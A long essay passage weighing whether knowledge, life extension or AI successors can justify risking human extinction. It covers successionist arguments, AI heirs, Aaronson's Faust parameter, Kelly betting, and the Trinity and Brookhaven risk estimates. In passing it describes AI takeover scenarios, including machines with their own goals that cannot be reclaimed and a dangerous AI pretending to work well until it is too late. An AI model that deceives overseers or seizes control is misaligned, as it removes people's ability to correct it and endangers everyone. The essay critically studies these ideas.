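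Another critic says that earlier generations who reasoned like this would have risked humanity's survival for any slim chance of living forever, and we would probably not be here. Binder (2021) similarly warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that it is rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity.

Someone who loves science may have a further reason to wait. One reader recalls suggesting to Bostrom that great achievements in science and art should count for something, and Bostrom replying that there would be plenty of time for them if we survive. That seems right, so the value of knowledge gives us no reason to hurry. If everyone's death might also end science, it gives us a reason for more caution.

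In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks Bostrom substitutes well-being for what people actually want. He expects that the average person would think you were mad if you offered them a thousand-year life in return for even a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030. Häggström considers it unacceptable paternalism to risk people's lives on the grounds that they misjudge their own interests. He would require at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

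Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a "deniability clause". Bostrom can tell anyone alarmed by the conclusions that they follow only from the person-affecting view, while policymakers may take them as advice. The accusation has some merit, because although Bostrom repeatedly limits his claims, he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without qualification. When Kulveit raised a similar worry, Bostrom conceded that people might well misuse the paper.

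On consent, Bostrom replied to Kulveit that the patient presumably makes the final decision about an operation, and that one can study the risks to inform that decision without saying who should make it. This is reasonable, but the analogy fails when the decision affects eight billion people. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody can refuse the launch of a superintelligence on their own behalf, and a dying person who would gladly take the risk can't take it alone.

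## The view that AI successors could carry science on

Unlike a dying person who gambles on superintelligence in the hope of surviving, some people say they would accept an outcome in which no humans survive. The journalist Sigal Samuel calls people with such views "AI successionists" in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). She describes talking to a researcher at a major AI company after a meeting in New York in September 2025. The researcher told her that it would be okay if humans didn't survive, because AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

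If AI successors kept making discoveries, someone who values science for its own sake would have less to regret about human extinction. It is uncertain whether they would, or whether they would be conscious of what they found. But successionists make several different claims, and few of them rest only on science:

- AI will replace humans, whatever we do.
- A good enough AI successor would be better than humanity carrying on.
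- If humanity is doomed anyway, an AI successor would be better than nothing.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A doctor can predict a patient's death without recommending it, and someone can prefer giving their house to a stranger over seeing it burn without wanting to move out.

### Predictions that AI will take over

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a well-known early version of the prediction in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In passages reproduced on organism.earth, he observes that people inherit culture as well as genes, and now keep much of that culture in libraries and computers, though it has so far needed living people to maintain it. He expected machines to take over their own maintenance, reproduction and improvement, after which culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next "without us".

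He also thought that people were badly suited to research. Platt (1995), in *Superhumanism*, quotes him as saying that the human form "clearly isn't designed to be a scientist". He complained that people need years of unnatural training and live just long enough to start figuring things out before their brains deteriorate.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) predicts a comfortable retirement for ordinary people on Earth. They would live on taxes on robot-run companies, and would keep the vote while denying it to the robots. Competition for human customers would force the companies to keep inventing things, so machines would do most of the research. The biggest and most dangerous projects would move into space. Anyone who wanted to become much more than human would also have to leave Earth and give up their legal standing as a human. When a company failed, its research division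 in space would have no owner and could redesign itself as it liked.

A year later Moravec told Platt that these machines would eventually want the Earth as well. He didn't think humanity would last long after that, although he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He refused to call this a demise because he saw the robots as a continuation of us, and a new generation of children doesn't mean the extinction of its parents. But parents die of old age, whereas these people would die because the robots wanted the Earth. Moravec also said he only wanted to give people a choice. They would choose to buy a housecleaning robot, and later a cleverer one. But people who buy a robot to clean the house haven't thereby agreed to let its descendants take the Earth.

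Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argues for the prediction in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says that no government or organization speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can decide how the world should be run. He also says that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He considers all of this certain.

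The step from intelligence to power is the easiest to doubt. Clever people often work for less clever ones, and Moravec thought engineers could build robots that enjoyed serving. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because Sutton counts "augmented humans" as possible successors. His prediction would come true if people enhanced their own brains and nobody died. Even if AI were certain to take power one day, that would not be a reason to welcome the change or let it happen before the people alive now have lived out their lives.

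### AI as humanity's offspring

Sutton welcomes the prospect of AI successors. He thinks the universe is passing from an age of replication to an age of design. People replicate intelligence by having children, without understanding how it works, but they would understand a mind they had designed and could improve it. He regards this understanding as a great success for science. He says we can choose to think of AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. In *The future of AI*, he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

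Patel replied that kinship isn't enough. The Nazis were human, and nobody would be happy to hand power to a new generation of them. He would want to give AI good values first, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether everyone can agree on any values, but he also said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. If he means that, he can't approve of an AI that kills people to make room for itself.

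In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2026) argues that AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he says, things have descendants when they cause similar things to exist later, and DNA is only one way of doing this. A novel has descendants if it leads other authors to write similar novels, and so does a pebble that knocks another pebble in the same direction, although that lineage soon stops. By this standard, an AI trained on the writings of physicists descends from them much as their students do. Hanson thinks that evolved creatures are indulgent towards even very different descendants, but wary of rivals living alongside them, even similar ones. He thinks advanced AIs are likely to be especially worth indulging, because they inherit so much of our culture and could spread so widely.

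One of Hanson's readers objected that people care about having children because biology and tradition have taught them to, and that using the same word for AIs gives nobody a reason to care about them. Hanson himself thinks descendants are more worth indulging if they do little harm to our other descendants, and an AI that killed everybody's children would do badly by that standard. If AIs arrive while we are still here, they will be our rivals as well as our descendants.

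Scheffler argued that much of what we do would lose its point if we knew humanity would end soon after our deaths. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* suggests that human-like artificial beings could supply the "collective afterlife" our projects need, so creating them might make our own lives more meaningful. This might satisfy a theoretical physicist, whose results robots could build on, but it would do little for a cancer researcher, whose work addresses a disease robots don't get.

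### The case for replacing ourselves on purpose

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives the most careful argument that a successor would be better than us. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds with any morally important trait of human minds, including consciousness, love and the ability to appreciate a beautiful theorem. He also assumes that we could leave out ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy, all of which we have only because evolution selected for survival rather than well-being.

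Shiller's moral premise is that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when we can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves, whoever those generations turn out to be. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by heating the planet and making life much worse for later generations, even though our choice would also change which people are born, so the victims would owe their existence to the policy that harmed them. Shiller infers that we must avoid choosing a future with much less well-being when we could have one with much more. If that is the reason, it applies equally to benefits.

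Shiller concludes that if the land and energy that support a thousand people could instead support ten thousand artificial minds, each with a better life than any human, we should let humanity die out and give those minds the resources. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation would have fewer human children, or none, and the last people would have their artificial offspring for company. He says this would be the "good and decent thing" to do, but he leaves open whether we would be obliged to do it and allows that people may have a right to natural children anyway.

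Shiller considers the objection that human imperfections make life richer. He replies that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if we had exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could give artificial minds whatever imperfections were good for them. Another objection is that we should improve human beings instead. He replies that bodies and brains are hard to fix and expensive to feed. If people value humanity for adding to the world's variety, he thinks that artificial creatures could be far more varied, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

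That last concession weakens his case for extinction, which depends on people and machines competing for the same resources. Bostrom put the number of stars in our supercluster at about ten trillion. If artificial minds could live around even a few of them, people could keep the Earth without depriving anyone of much. Moravec imagined human retirement in roughly this way, up to the point in his scenario when the machines return.

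Someone who accepts neutrality about creating people might still find Shiller's premise hard to reject, because he is partly comparing two possible next generations, one human and one artificial. It seems to matter that whoever comes next lives well. A contractualist like Finneron-Burns could answer that artificial minds we never create have no complaint against us. But by the same reasoning, future victims of global warming who would not otherwise have existed would have no complaint. Shiller admits that sceptics may treat his conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is false, and invites them to say which.

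Science plays only a small part in Shiller's argument. The AI successors Shiller describes would live better lives than ours, and philosophical insight and an appreciation of mathematics might help make those lives better. But he doesn't give greater scientific discovery as a reason for them to replace us.

### The worthy successor

Moravec used the phrase "worthy successor" in 1994. Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, has since built a series of interviews and meetings around it. According to a Wired report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be a mind so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide how life develops. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes a more detailed standard, under which a successor must exceed all of humanity in capability,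 intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently) moral value".

At the New York meeting, Faggella compared humanity to a torch and consciousness to the flame it carries. The flame stood for the capacity for experience and moral value, which may be the rarest thing in the universe. If AI could carry it much further and have experiences better than any we can imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? In *Martin Rees*, an episode of his podcast, Faggella interviews the British cosmologist. According to the episode's subtitle, Rees's position is that we should step aside if AIs are conscious.

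People can use a flame to light a second torch without putting out the first, so the argument might show that we should create conscious AI, but not that we should make way for it. Faggella's standard also mixes moral qualities with others that an AI could have without deserving anything. A system could be more capable than all of humanity, and much harder to destroy, without having any experiences. The word "subsequently" seems to imply that moral value follows from intelligence and power, which needs its own argument.

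It is also hard to tell whether a successor is worthy. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, points out that some users of ChatGPT 4o, a much weaker system than today's, became emotionally dependent on it and campaigned for its rights. It had won them over without making any obvious progress in moral philosophy. A cleverer AI might convince us, through persuasive skill alone, that we would gladly let it determine the future.

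It is unclear how many people hold these views. Samuel reports that the New York meeting drew employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as people from think tanks that shape US AI policy, and that the audience applauded Faggella loudly. She considers the movement highly influential. But the meeting was an invitation-only event on this subject, and not everyone there agreed about the end of humanity. Some wanted to merge with machines, and one biologist expected only a select group to make the transition. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

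### Why successionist ideas might spread

Kulveit expects such ideas to become more popular whether or not they are true. Many people who build powerful AI know the arguments that it could destroy humanity, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad that machines may make human abilities pointless, or afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history. A theory that presents replacement by AI as noble or inevitable relieves this discomfort. An engineer who accepts it can feel proud of helping to end humanity instead of worrying about it.

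Kulveit thinks people assemble such theories from ideas they already have. Some environmentalists teach that humans are a blight on the Earth. Campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals have made people wary of excluding anyone from moral concern, so preferring humans to machines can sound like bigotry. Chatbots may add to the effect by talking about their own moral status or partnership with humans.

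This explanation is plausible, and he has observed the people concerned first-hand, but he doesn't test it against other explanations. Even if it survived such a test, it wouldn't show that successionism is false. A person may believe that a lump is harmless because the alternative is frightening, and still be right. One reader complained that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering them, and that someone could write a similar essay about people who fear AI. Shiller attributes resistance to his conclusion to bias in favour of our own species, but neither psychological explanation helps to decide whether his premises are true.

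Kulveit does think successionism is false and dangerous, and offers separate reasons. One is that people defend the modest claim that some form of succession might be desirable one day, then act as if they had defended the kind we are likely to get if nobody intervenes. Another is that we don't yet understand consciousness or value well enough to know what we would lose.

### Handing over power without dying out

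Succession is different from handover, in which people put AI in charge because they expect it to serve them better than human rulers do. A successionist would let AI override people's interests or do without people. Someone who favours handover wants people to live well, and may think that an AI in office could be more honest than most politicians.

A president who wants to become a dictator, for example, needs soldiers who will obey, and human soldiers may refuse. If machines replace them, that protection disappears unless the machines are loyal to democracy and not to whoever gives the orders, so democracy's survival would depend on the machines' values. A bolder proposal is to let an AI run for president, and a still bolder one is a parliament of AIs, each representing one citizen's views.

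If a handover worked, people would survive and science could go on, even if machines did most of it. Kulveit accepts that a future humanity may want some kind of handover, but thinks people could first become much wiser, both individually and collectively. A strong reason to wait is that the machines might turn out to have goals of their own. People who had given them control of the army might then be unable to take it back, and a handover meant to benefit people could end with the machines replacing them.

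### A successor as insurance

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) oppose replacing humans with AI. They think humans collectively have intrinsic value, and that if we are alone in the universe, our extinction might remove most or all of its value. But if a slow disaster such as an incurable virus made extinction likely, they would want to save what they could by preparing artificial heirs.

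Lavazza and Vilaça imagine humanoid robots that copy particular people, an idea inspired by Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to take the place of her sick daughter. Each robot would study the person's voice, habits and tastes, and store memories as stories, images and sounds. Its makers could leave out antisocial tendencies. They probably couldn't build billions of such robots, so someone would have to choose whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting an algorithm choose.

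They accept that the robots would probably not be conscious as we are and would preserve only part of what is valuable about us. But the robots might behave well towards one another, and they could try to restart life from chemicals or speed up evolution until beings like us existed again. Knowledge would then be clearly useful, since the robots would need a great deal of biology to bring conscious life back.

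Lavazza and Vilaça consider the case in which AI is itself the disaster. If enough AI successors were ready in time, they might be able to stop the rogue AI. If they failed, the rogue AI might itself count as a "super-successor", since humans had created and educated it. Lavazza and Vilaça compare the rogue AI to Cain, who killed his brother but had both good and bad descendants.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, replies that a network of friendly AIs able to protect the heirs from a rogue superintelligence should also be able to protect humanity, in which case we wouldn't need heirs. If the friendly AIs weren't strong enough, the heirs would survive only if the rogue happened to leave them alone, so they would be poor insurance. He also doubts that the rogue itself would be a tolerable successor. In the usual scenarios, it is an unconscious tool that pursues a goal in a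 perverse way, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure quickly.

This objection is strong when AI causes the extinction but weaker when something else does. Robots can't catch a virus, so building some that outlast a pandemic might be much easier than finding a treatment in time. Lavazza and Vilaça note that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. Erler grants that it could be irresponsible to plan only for success. But he questions how much the heirs would be worth if they had no experiences, and thinks the case for creating them would be much better if they were conscious.

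Someone who values AI successors must still decide how much effort to divert from preventing extinction to preparing them. Suppose that the successors would preserve a tenth of the future value that extinction would destroy, and that preparations have an even chance of working. Preparing them is then worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by a twentieth, for example from 10% to 9.5%. This comparison leaves out the lives of the eight billion existing people, including those who paid for the preparations and their families, whom only prevention would save.

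### The claim of the people who would be replaced

Samuel replies to the successionists that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". She doesn't think humanity must stay as it is, since people have always changed themselves with tools and diets, but she thinks people should decide which changes they want. However, her argument would also apply to conscious AIs, who would be valuable to themselves and could outnumber us.

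A better humanist reply is that existing people have a claim not to be killed, whatever would replace them. This reply doesn't depend on humans being more valuable than AIs. A landlord may not kill his tenants to make room for a happier family, even if the new family are brilliant scientists. Contractualists like Finneron-Burns would accept this claim, and so would many people who reject contractualism.

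This reply doesn't affect Shiller's proposal, since in his version nobody dies early. But the proposal would still require nearly everyone to stop having human children, and Kulveit doubts that people would choose this freely. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he thinks successionists could get their way mainly through force or trickery.

A developer who holds this view could also cause human extinction by taking risks. Suppose the head of an AI company would never kill anyone on purpose, but believes that AI successors would preserve 90% of the value of the future if humans died out. If launching a system carries a 20% chance of human extinction, she may estimate the expected loss at only 2% of that value and decide that the launch is worthwhile. Each person alive would still face a 20% chance of being killed.

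## Whether knowledge can justify a risk to everyone's life

Someone might also accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of what people would learn if they survived. Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?* (2023), confesses that his Faust parameter, the largest risk of catastrophe he would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, might be as high as 0.02, or 2%. The questions he has in mind range from what preceded the Big Bang to the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic proved with the company's own AI in November 2026, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

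Aaronson adds that he wouldn't want the answers if the whole human race died immediately afterwards. The bargain he would accept has a 98% chance that people live on and know the answers. So he is claiming that living people might reasonably run some risk for the sake of discovery, not that discovery could make up for extinction.

Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2% is the risk he would accept, but some readers took it as his estimate of the danger from AI. A few weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he pointed out that he had never said this and gave a separate estimate, also about 2%, of the chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. One reader objected that the danger was at least 30%, in which case a Faust parameter of 0.02 would be a reason to stop.

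Aaronson has since become more worried. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 review of the book of that name, says that governments need a more cautious approach to AI. By September 2026, he was describing alarm at how fast AI had advanced, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson 2026). But a person can come to see AI as more dangerous without changing their mind about what the answers would be worth.

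### The price of a 2% risk

If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 2% risk to about 8.3 billion people would mean 166 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. That is roughly twice the death toll of the Second World War. The trade sounds much better when described for one person. Someone with 40 years left would lose about ten months of life expectancy, and a curious person might well give that up to find out why anything exists.

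To see what the parameter implies, let *V* be the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy, *K* the extra value of having the answers, and *p* the risk. The gamble is worth taking if

(1 − *p*) × (*V* + *K*) > *V*

The gamble breaks even when *K* = *pV* / (1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.02, *K* is a forty-ninth of *V*, so Aaronson values the answers at about 2% of everything else at stake. If only existing people count, that is the ten months of life each. If we include Sagan's 500 trillion future people, it is about ten trillion lives.

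A longtermist could reply that future people would have the answers too, which makes the answers more valuable. But the benefit of the gamble then depends on whether humanity would find them without AI. Suppose that humanity will last a million years, that each year of knowing the answers is equally valuable, and that people would discover them without AI in a thousand years. The gamble then brings only a thousandth of the benefit, and the acceptable risk falls from 2% to about 0.002%. Someone who expects people to find the answers slowly without AI should therefore have a much lower Faust parameter than someone who thinks they would never find them without it. Bostrom's threshold of 97% doesn't apply here, because it is based on longer lives and doesn't count knowledge as valuable in itself.

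### Staking everything on a good bet

Aaronson also warned against stopping a technology out of fear. Activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s thought they were saving the world, but he thinks they increased our dependence on fossil fuels and helped cause today's climate crisis. Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). He agrees about nuclear power and considers science and technology excellent bets in general. But he thinks you should never stake everything on one bet, however good, and that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is such a bet. His argument applies to the Faust parameter, although he doesn't discuss it.

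Alexander relies on the Kelly criterion, a rule from finance for deciding how much to bet. Suppose you start with $1,000 and can bet any amount once a day, double or nothing, on a coin flip that you guess correctly 75% of the time. Each dollar you bet becomes $1.50 on average, so betting everything every day gives the highest average balance, about $7,600 after five days. But one wrong guess leaves you with nothing, so only 24% of people who play this way would have any money after five days. They would have $32,000 each, which is why the average is so high.

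The Kelly criterion picks the share of your money, *f*, that makes it grow fastest over a long series of bets. When you can win as much as you stake and your chance of winning is *p*, this means maximizing

*p* × ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*)

The solution is *f* = 2*p* − 1, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. *Kelly Bet on Everything* gives the example of a bet with a 55% chance of success, where the right stake is 10% of your money. With a 75% chance, the stake is half.

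| Share staked each day | Average growth per day | Typical growth per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 14% |
| 90% | 45% | −9% |
| 100% | 50% | −100% |

*Results of betting on a coin flip with a 75% chance of winning. Typical growth is the daily rate over a long series in which three guesses in four are right.*

People who stake 90% do better on average than people who stake half, yet nearly all of them end up with almost nothing.

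Alexander imagines humanity trying ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly. Some people would die in accidents, and the rest would live in safety and abundance. If each technology instead had an even chance of killing everyone, humanity would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten. If the risk were Aaronson's 2% each time, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving ten technologies, but less than an even chance of surviving 35. Aaronson could answer that he would accept the risk only once, because it would bring all the answers together. But developers release one system after another, and someone who accepted a 2% risk each time would soon have accepted a total risk far above 2%.

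Several readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that the Kelly criterion suits only people with a particular attitude to money. It maximizes the logarithm of wealth, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* also rejects the common argument that the rule follows simply from betting many times. Someone who valued every dollar equally should stake everything each day, even though they would almost certainly be ruined eventually. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* says the founders of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX held a similar view about doing good, and would have accepted an endless series of double-or-nothing flips.

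The Kelly criterion doesn't give a believable answer about extinction. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a strict follower would refuse even the tiniest chance of losing everything, whatever the reward. Alexander doesn't go that far. He says every technology, including the first vaccine, has some chance of destroying the world, and he doesn't think we should always refuse. His argument is a good reason to treat total loss as worse than its expected value suggests, but it doesn't determine what anyone's Faust parameter should be.

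Another reader replied that refusing a technology is the real all-or-nothing bet. This would be true if humanity were doomed without AI, and Alexander finds it depressing to imagine that nobody ever tries to build it. But people who postpone AI can still change their minds later, which they couldn't do if AI had killed them. A third reader thought the criterion supports AI research, because each new system is a small bet and developers can go further if it turns out well. That is sensible as long as they can recognize a bad result and survive it. Alexander fears that a dangerous AI would pretend to work well until it was too late.

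### The atmosphere and the atomic bomb

Physicists considered a risk to everyone's life during the Second World War. In 1942 Edward Teller asked colleagues in Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might then set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took this seriously enough to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. The physicist Hans Bethe told the story in an interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). Bethe did the calculation and found such a reaction "incredibly unlikely".

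Teller and two colleagues later made a more detailed calculation. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* cites a 1947 official history, which said that the air would lose energy faster than fusion could produce it, however hot it became. The laboratory tested the first bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945, although the scientists had not proved that every conceivable reaction was impossible. The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Teller's report mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way, and called for further work. The report gave no figure for the risk.

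Even so, the figure of three in a million became famous. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in *The American Weekly* that Compton had been willing to go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below that, and that the calculations came out slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would mean some 7,000 expected deaths. Aaronson's 2% is nearly 7,000 times as high.

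The evidence for Compton's threshold is poor. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus notes that many of Compton's quotes in Buck's article match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since he would surely have corrected such a damaging claim if it were false, but can't see how any calculation could have produced it.

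In later life Bethe insisted that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, not just improbable. Earlier, according to Time, he had told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that it was "extremely unlikely". He was right about Trinity, but confident calculations can be wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Anyone who relies on a calculated risk of catastrophe therefore has to allow for an error in the calculation, which may be much more likely than the catastrophe was calculated to be.

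The scientists in 1945 also had more than knowledge at stake. Compton and Oppenheimer had continued because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. That reason no longer applied by the time of the test, since Germany had surrendered two months earlier, although the war with Japan continued.

### The collider at Brookhaven

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in a new collider. The main benefit would be knowledge, but some people worried that the collisions might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn any nucleus it touched into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had convincing theoretical reasons to think such particles couldn't exist or that the collider couldn't make them, but two teams also looked for evidence that didn't depend entirely on the theory.

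They argued that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist and astronomers should see stars turning into strange matter. One team concluded that the chance of sudden catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years was less than 2 in 100 million. It called this "a safe and stringent upper bound" and said that running the collider for 500 million years would be safe. Kent points out that this is an error, because 500 million years is 50 million runs of ten years, and at the stated limit one would expect the collider to destroy the Earth about once in that time.

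The other team at first thought that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suspects a mistake about exponents. On the team's most cautious assumptions, if the collider were certain to cause a catastrophe, about 10,000 dangerous strangelets would be expected on the Moon over its lifetime, which the Moon's survival rules out. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, only about one would be expected. The Moon would then have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is hardly reassuring. After Kent's criticism, the team withdrew its remarks about safety, improved its limits, and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable.

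Kent's main objection is that none of these limits was low enough. With six billion people alive at the time, a chance of 2 in 100 million meant 120 expected deaths. He thinks no government would have allowed the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people, however interesting the physics. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent replies that people normally care more about large losses than expected value suggests, which is why they buy insurance. A small chance of killing everyone should therefore count as at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people.

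To find an acceptable level, Kent starts from British rules on nuclear waste, which limit the risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people to one in a million per year. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from a catastrophe that would kill all six billion people alive gives a limit of about one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year. That limit doesn't count future people. If ten billion people live at a time, each for a century, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is over ten million times the six billion, so counting future people lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² per year.

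| Case | Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths among people alive at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 2% | 166 million |
| Threshold attributed to Compton | 3 in a million | 7,000 |
| Brookhaven, weakest revised limit | 1 in 100,000 over ten years | 60,000 |
| Brookhaven, other team's main limit | 2 in 100 million over ten years | 120 |
| Kent, existing people only | 10⁻¹⁵ per year | 6 in a million |
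| Kent, counting future lives | 10⁻²² per year | Less than 1 in a trillion |

*The Brookhaven figures are upper limits, and the true risk may have been zero.*

Kent accepts that the risk from the collider was exactly zero if current theory is right, and he doesn't say that the collider was dangerous. He criticizes the laboratory for relying on limits on the risk that were not nearly as reassuring as it claimed.

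Kent's own limits are open to question. Rules for nuclear waste are unusually strict, and we tolerate far more danger from cars. It is also hard to see how anyone could establish a probability of 10⁻²² for a new technology, since the chance of an error in the reasoning must be larger than that. Kent concedes that his limits might have to change if they would halt all progress, but doesn't think anyone has shown that they would. He also accepts that scientific progress could save future lives, which might justify a somewhat higher risk but wouldn't make it negligible. Brookhaven's defenders could at least cite the Moon's survival under cosmic rays as evidence that the risk was small. No natural event is comparable to the launch of a superintelligence, so nobody can put a similar limit on the danger from AI.

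### Risking other people's lives

A physicist who would accept a 2% chance of dying to learn the true theory of gravity may be choosing reasonably, as a mountaineer does, and doesn't need anyone's permission. Faust, too, bargained only with his own soul. But Aaronson's parameter concerns a catastrophe for everyone, including people who would much rather see their children grow up than know what preceded the Big Bang. A high parameter may explain how someone would vote, but it doesn't give them the authority to decide for others.

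Medical researchers need their subjects' consent, however valuable the knowledge would be. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which American judges set out after trying Nazi doctors, makes voluntary consent essential. It also forbids experiments that researchers expect to kill or disable people, except perhaps where the researchers are subjects themselves. AI developers would die with everyone else in a catastrophe, but under the Code they would still need other people's consent to the risk.

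Eight billion people can't all consent, if only because many are small children, and a rule requiring everyone's agreement would let one person stop anything. Häggström's standard, agreement by a solid majority of the world's population, is more realistic. But a majority doesn't normally have the right to endanger a minority just to satisfy its curiosity. Another possible standard is what people would agree to if they were well informed. This supports taking risks for medicine more than for knowledge, because almost anyone might need a cure for cancer, while the answer to a question about the Big Bang would mean a great deal to some people and nothing to others. Knowledge is therefore a weaker reason than health for putting people at risk without asking them.

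One can also object that people have a right not to be used for someone else's purposes. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. An AI catastrophe would be different, because the developers wouldn't need or want anyone to die. The objection is stronger if a company releases a system partly to find out whether it is dangerous, because the company is then experimenting on the public without their consent.

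If nobody could ever impose a risk of death without consent, ordinary life would be impossible, since even driving to work endangers pedestrians a little. When people ask who gave OpenAI the right to release language models to an unsuspecting world, Aaronson replies that one could ask the same about the people who introduced the printing press, electricity and cars. He also asks what right anyone has to take the models away now, and warns that restricting a technology takes government force.

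These precedents show that inventors have never needed everyone's permission, but not that any amount of risk is acceptable. Driving is easier to defend because most people benefit from roads, many of them impose similar risks on one another, and they can lower the speed limit if too many people die. A few AI companies would impose a risk of killing everyone on billions of people who impose no comparable risk on them, and nobody would be left to change the rules if everyone died. In expected deaths, a 2% chance of killing everyone equals roughly 140 years of road accidents, which kill about 1.2 million people a year.

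Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a related defence, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might wipe out humanity, and Kent puts the natural extinction risk at about one in a billion per year. He doubts that one danger can excuse another, easily avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent would get little sympathy for pointing out that everyone dies of something. Aaronson's 2% would fail the test anyway, since it is about 20 million times the natural annual risk.

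Kent also objects to how Brookhaven made its decision, because scientists chosen by the laboratory applied their own standards of acceptable risk. He wants society to agree on limits in advance and to hear from experts with no stake in the experiment. For AI, limits set by one country would not be enough, because its government can't consent for people elsewhere, who would face the same danger.

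## How much extinction risk economic models accept for progress

Even a government that had its citizens' consent would have to decide how much risk to accept in return for progress. Economists have tried to calculate this with the methods that agencies use to decide how much to spend on safer roads. They imagine a planner who wants people's lives to go as well as possible and weighs the gains from growth against the risk of extinction. Depending on the assumptions, the planner may accept a one in three chance of extinction or almost none.

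### How long to run a dangerous AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones set out a model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). AI raises economic growth to a yearly rate *g*, but each year it runs, it has a chance *d* of killing everyone. The planner chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. Consumption per person (what each person buys and uses) grows by a factor of *e*^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability *e*^(−*dT*). To keep the mathematics simple, the model assumes that all the growth and danger come at once and that survivors keep the higher level of consumption permanently.

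The planner also needs to know what a year of life is worth. Jones starts from about $10 million per life, a common figure in American safety policy. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year. The ratio of this value to the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000 is *v*, which is about six.

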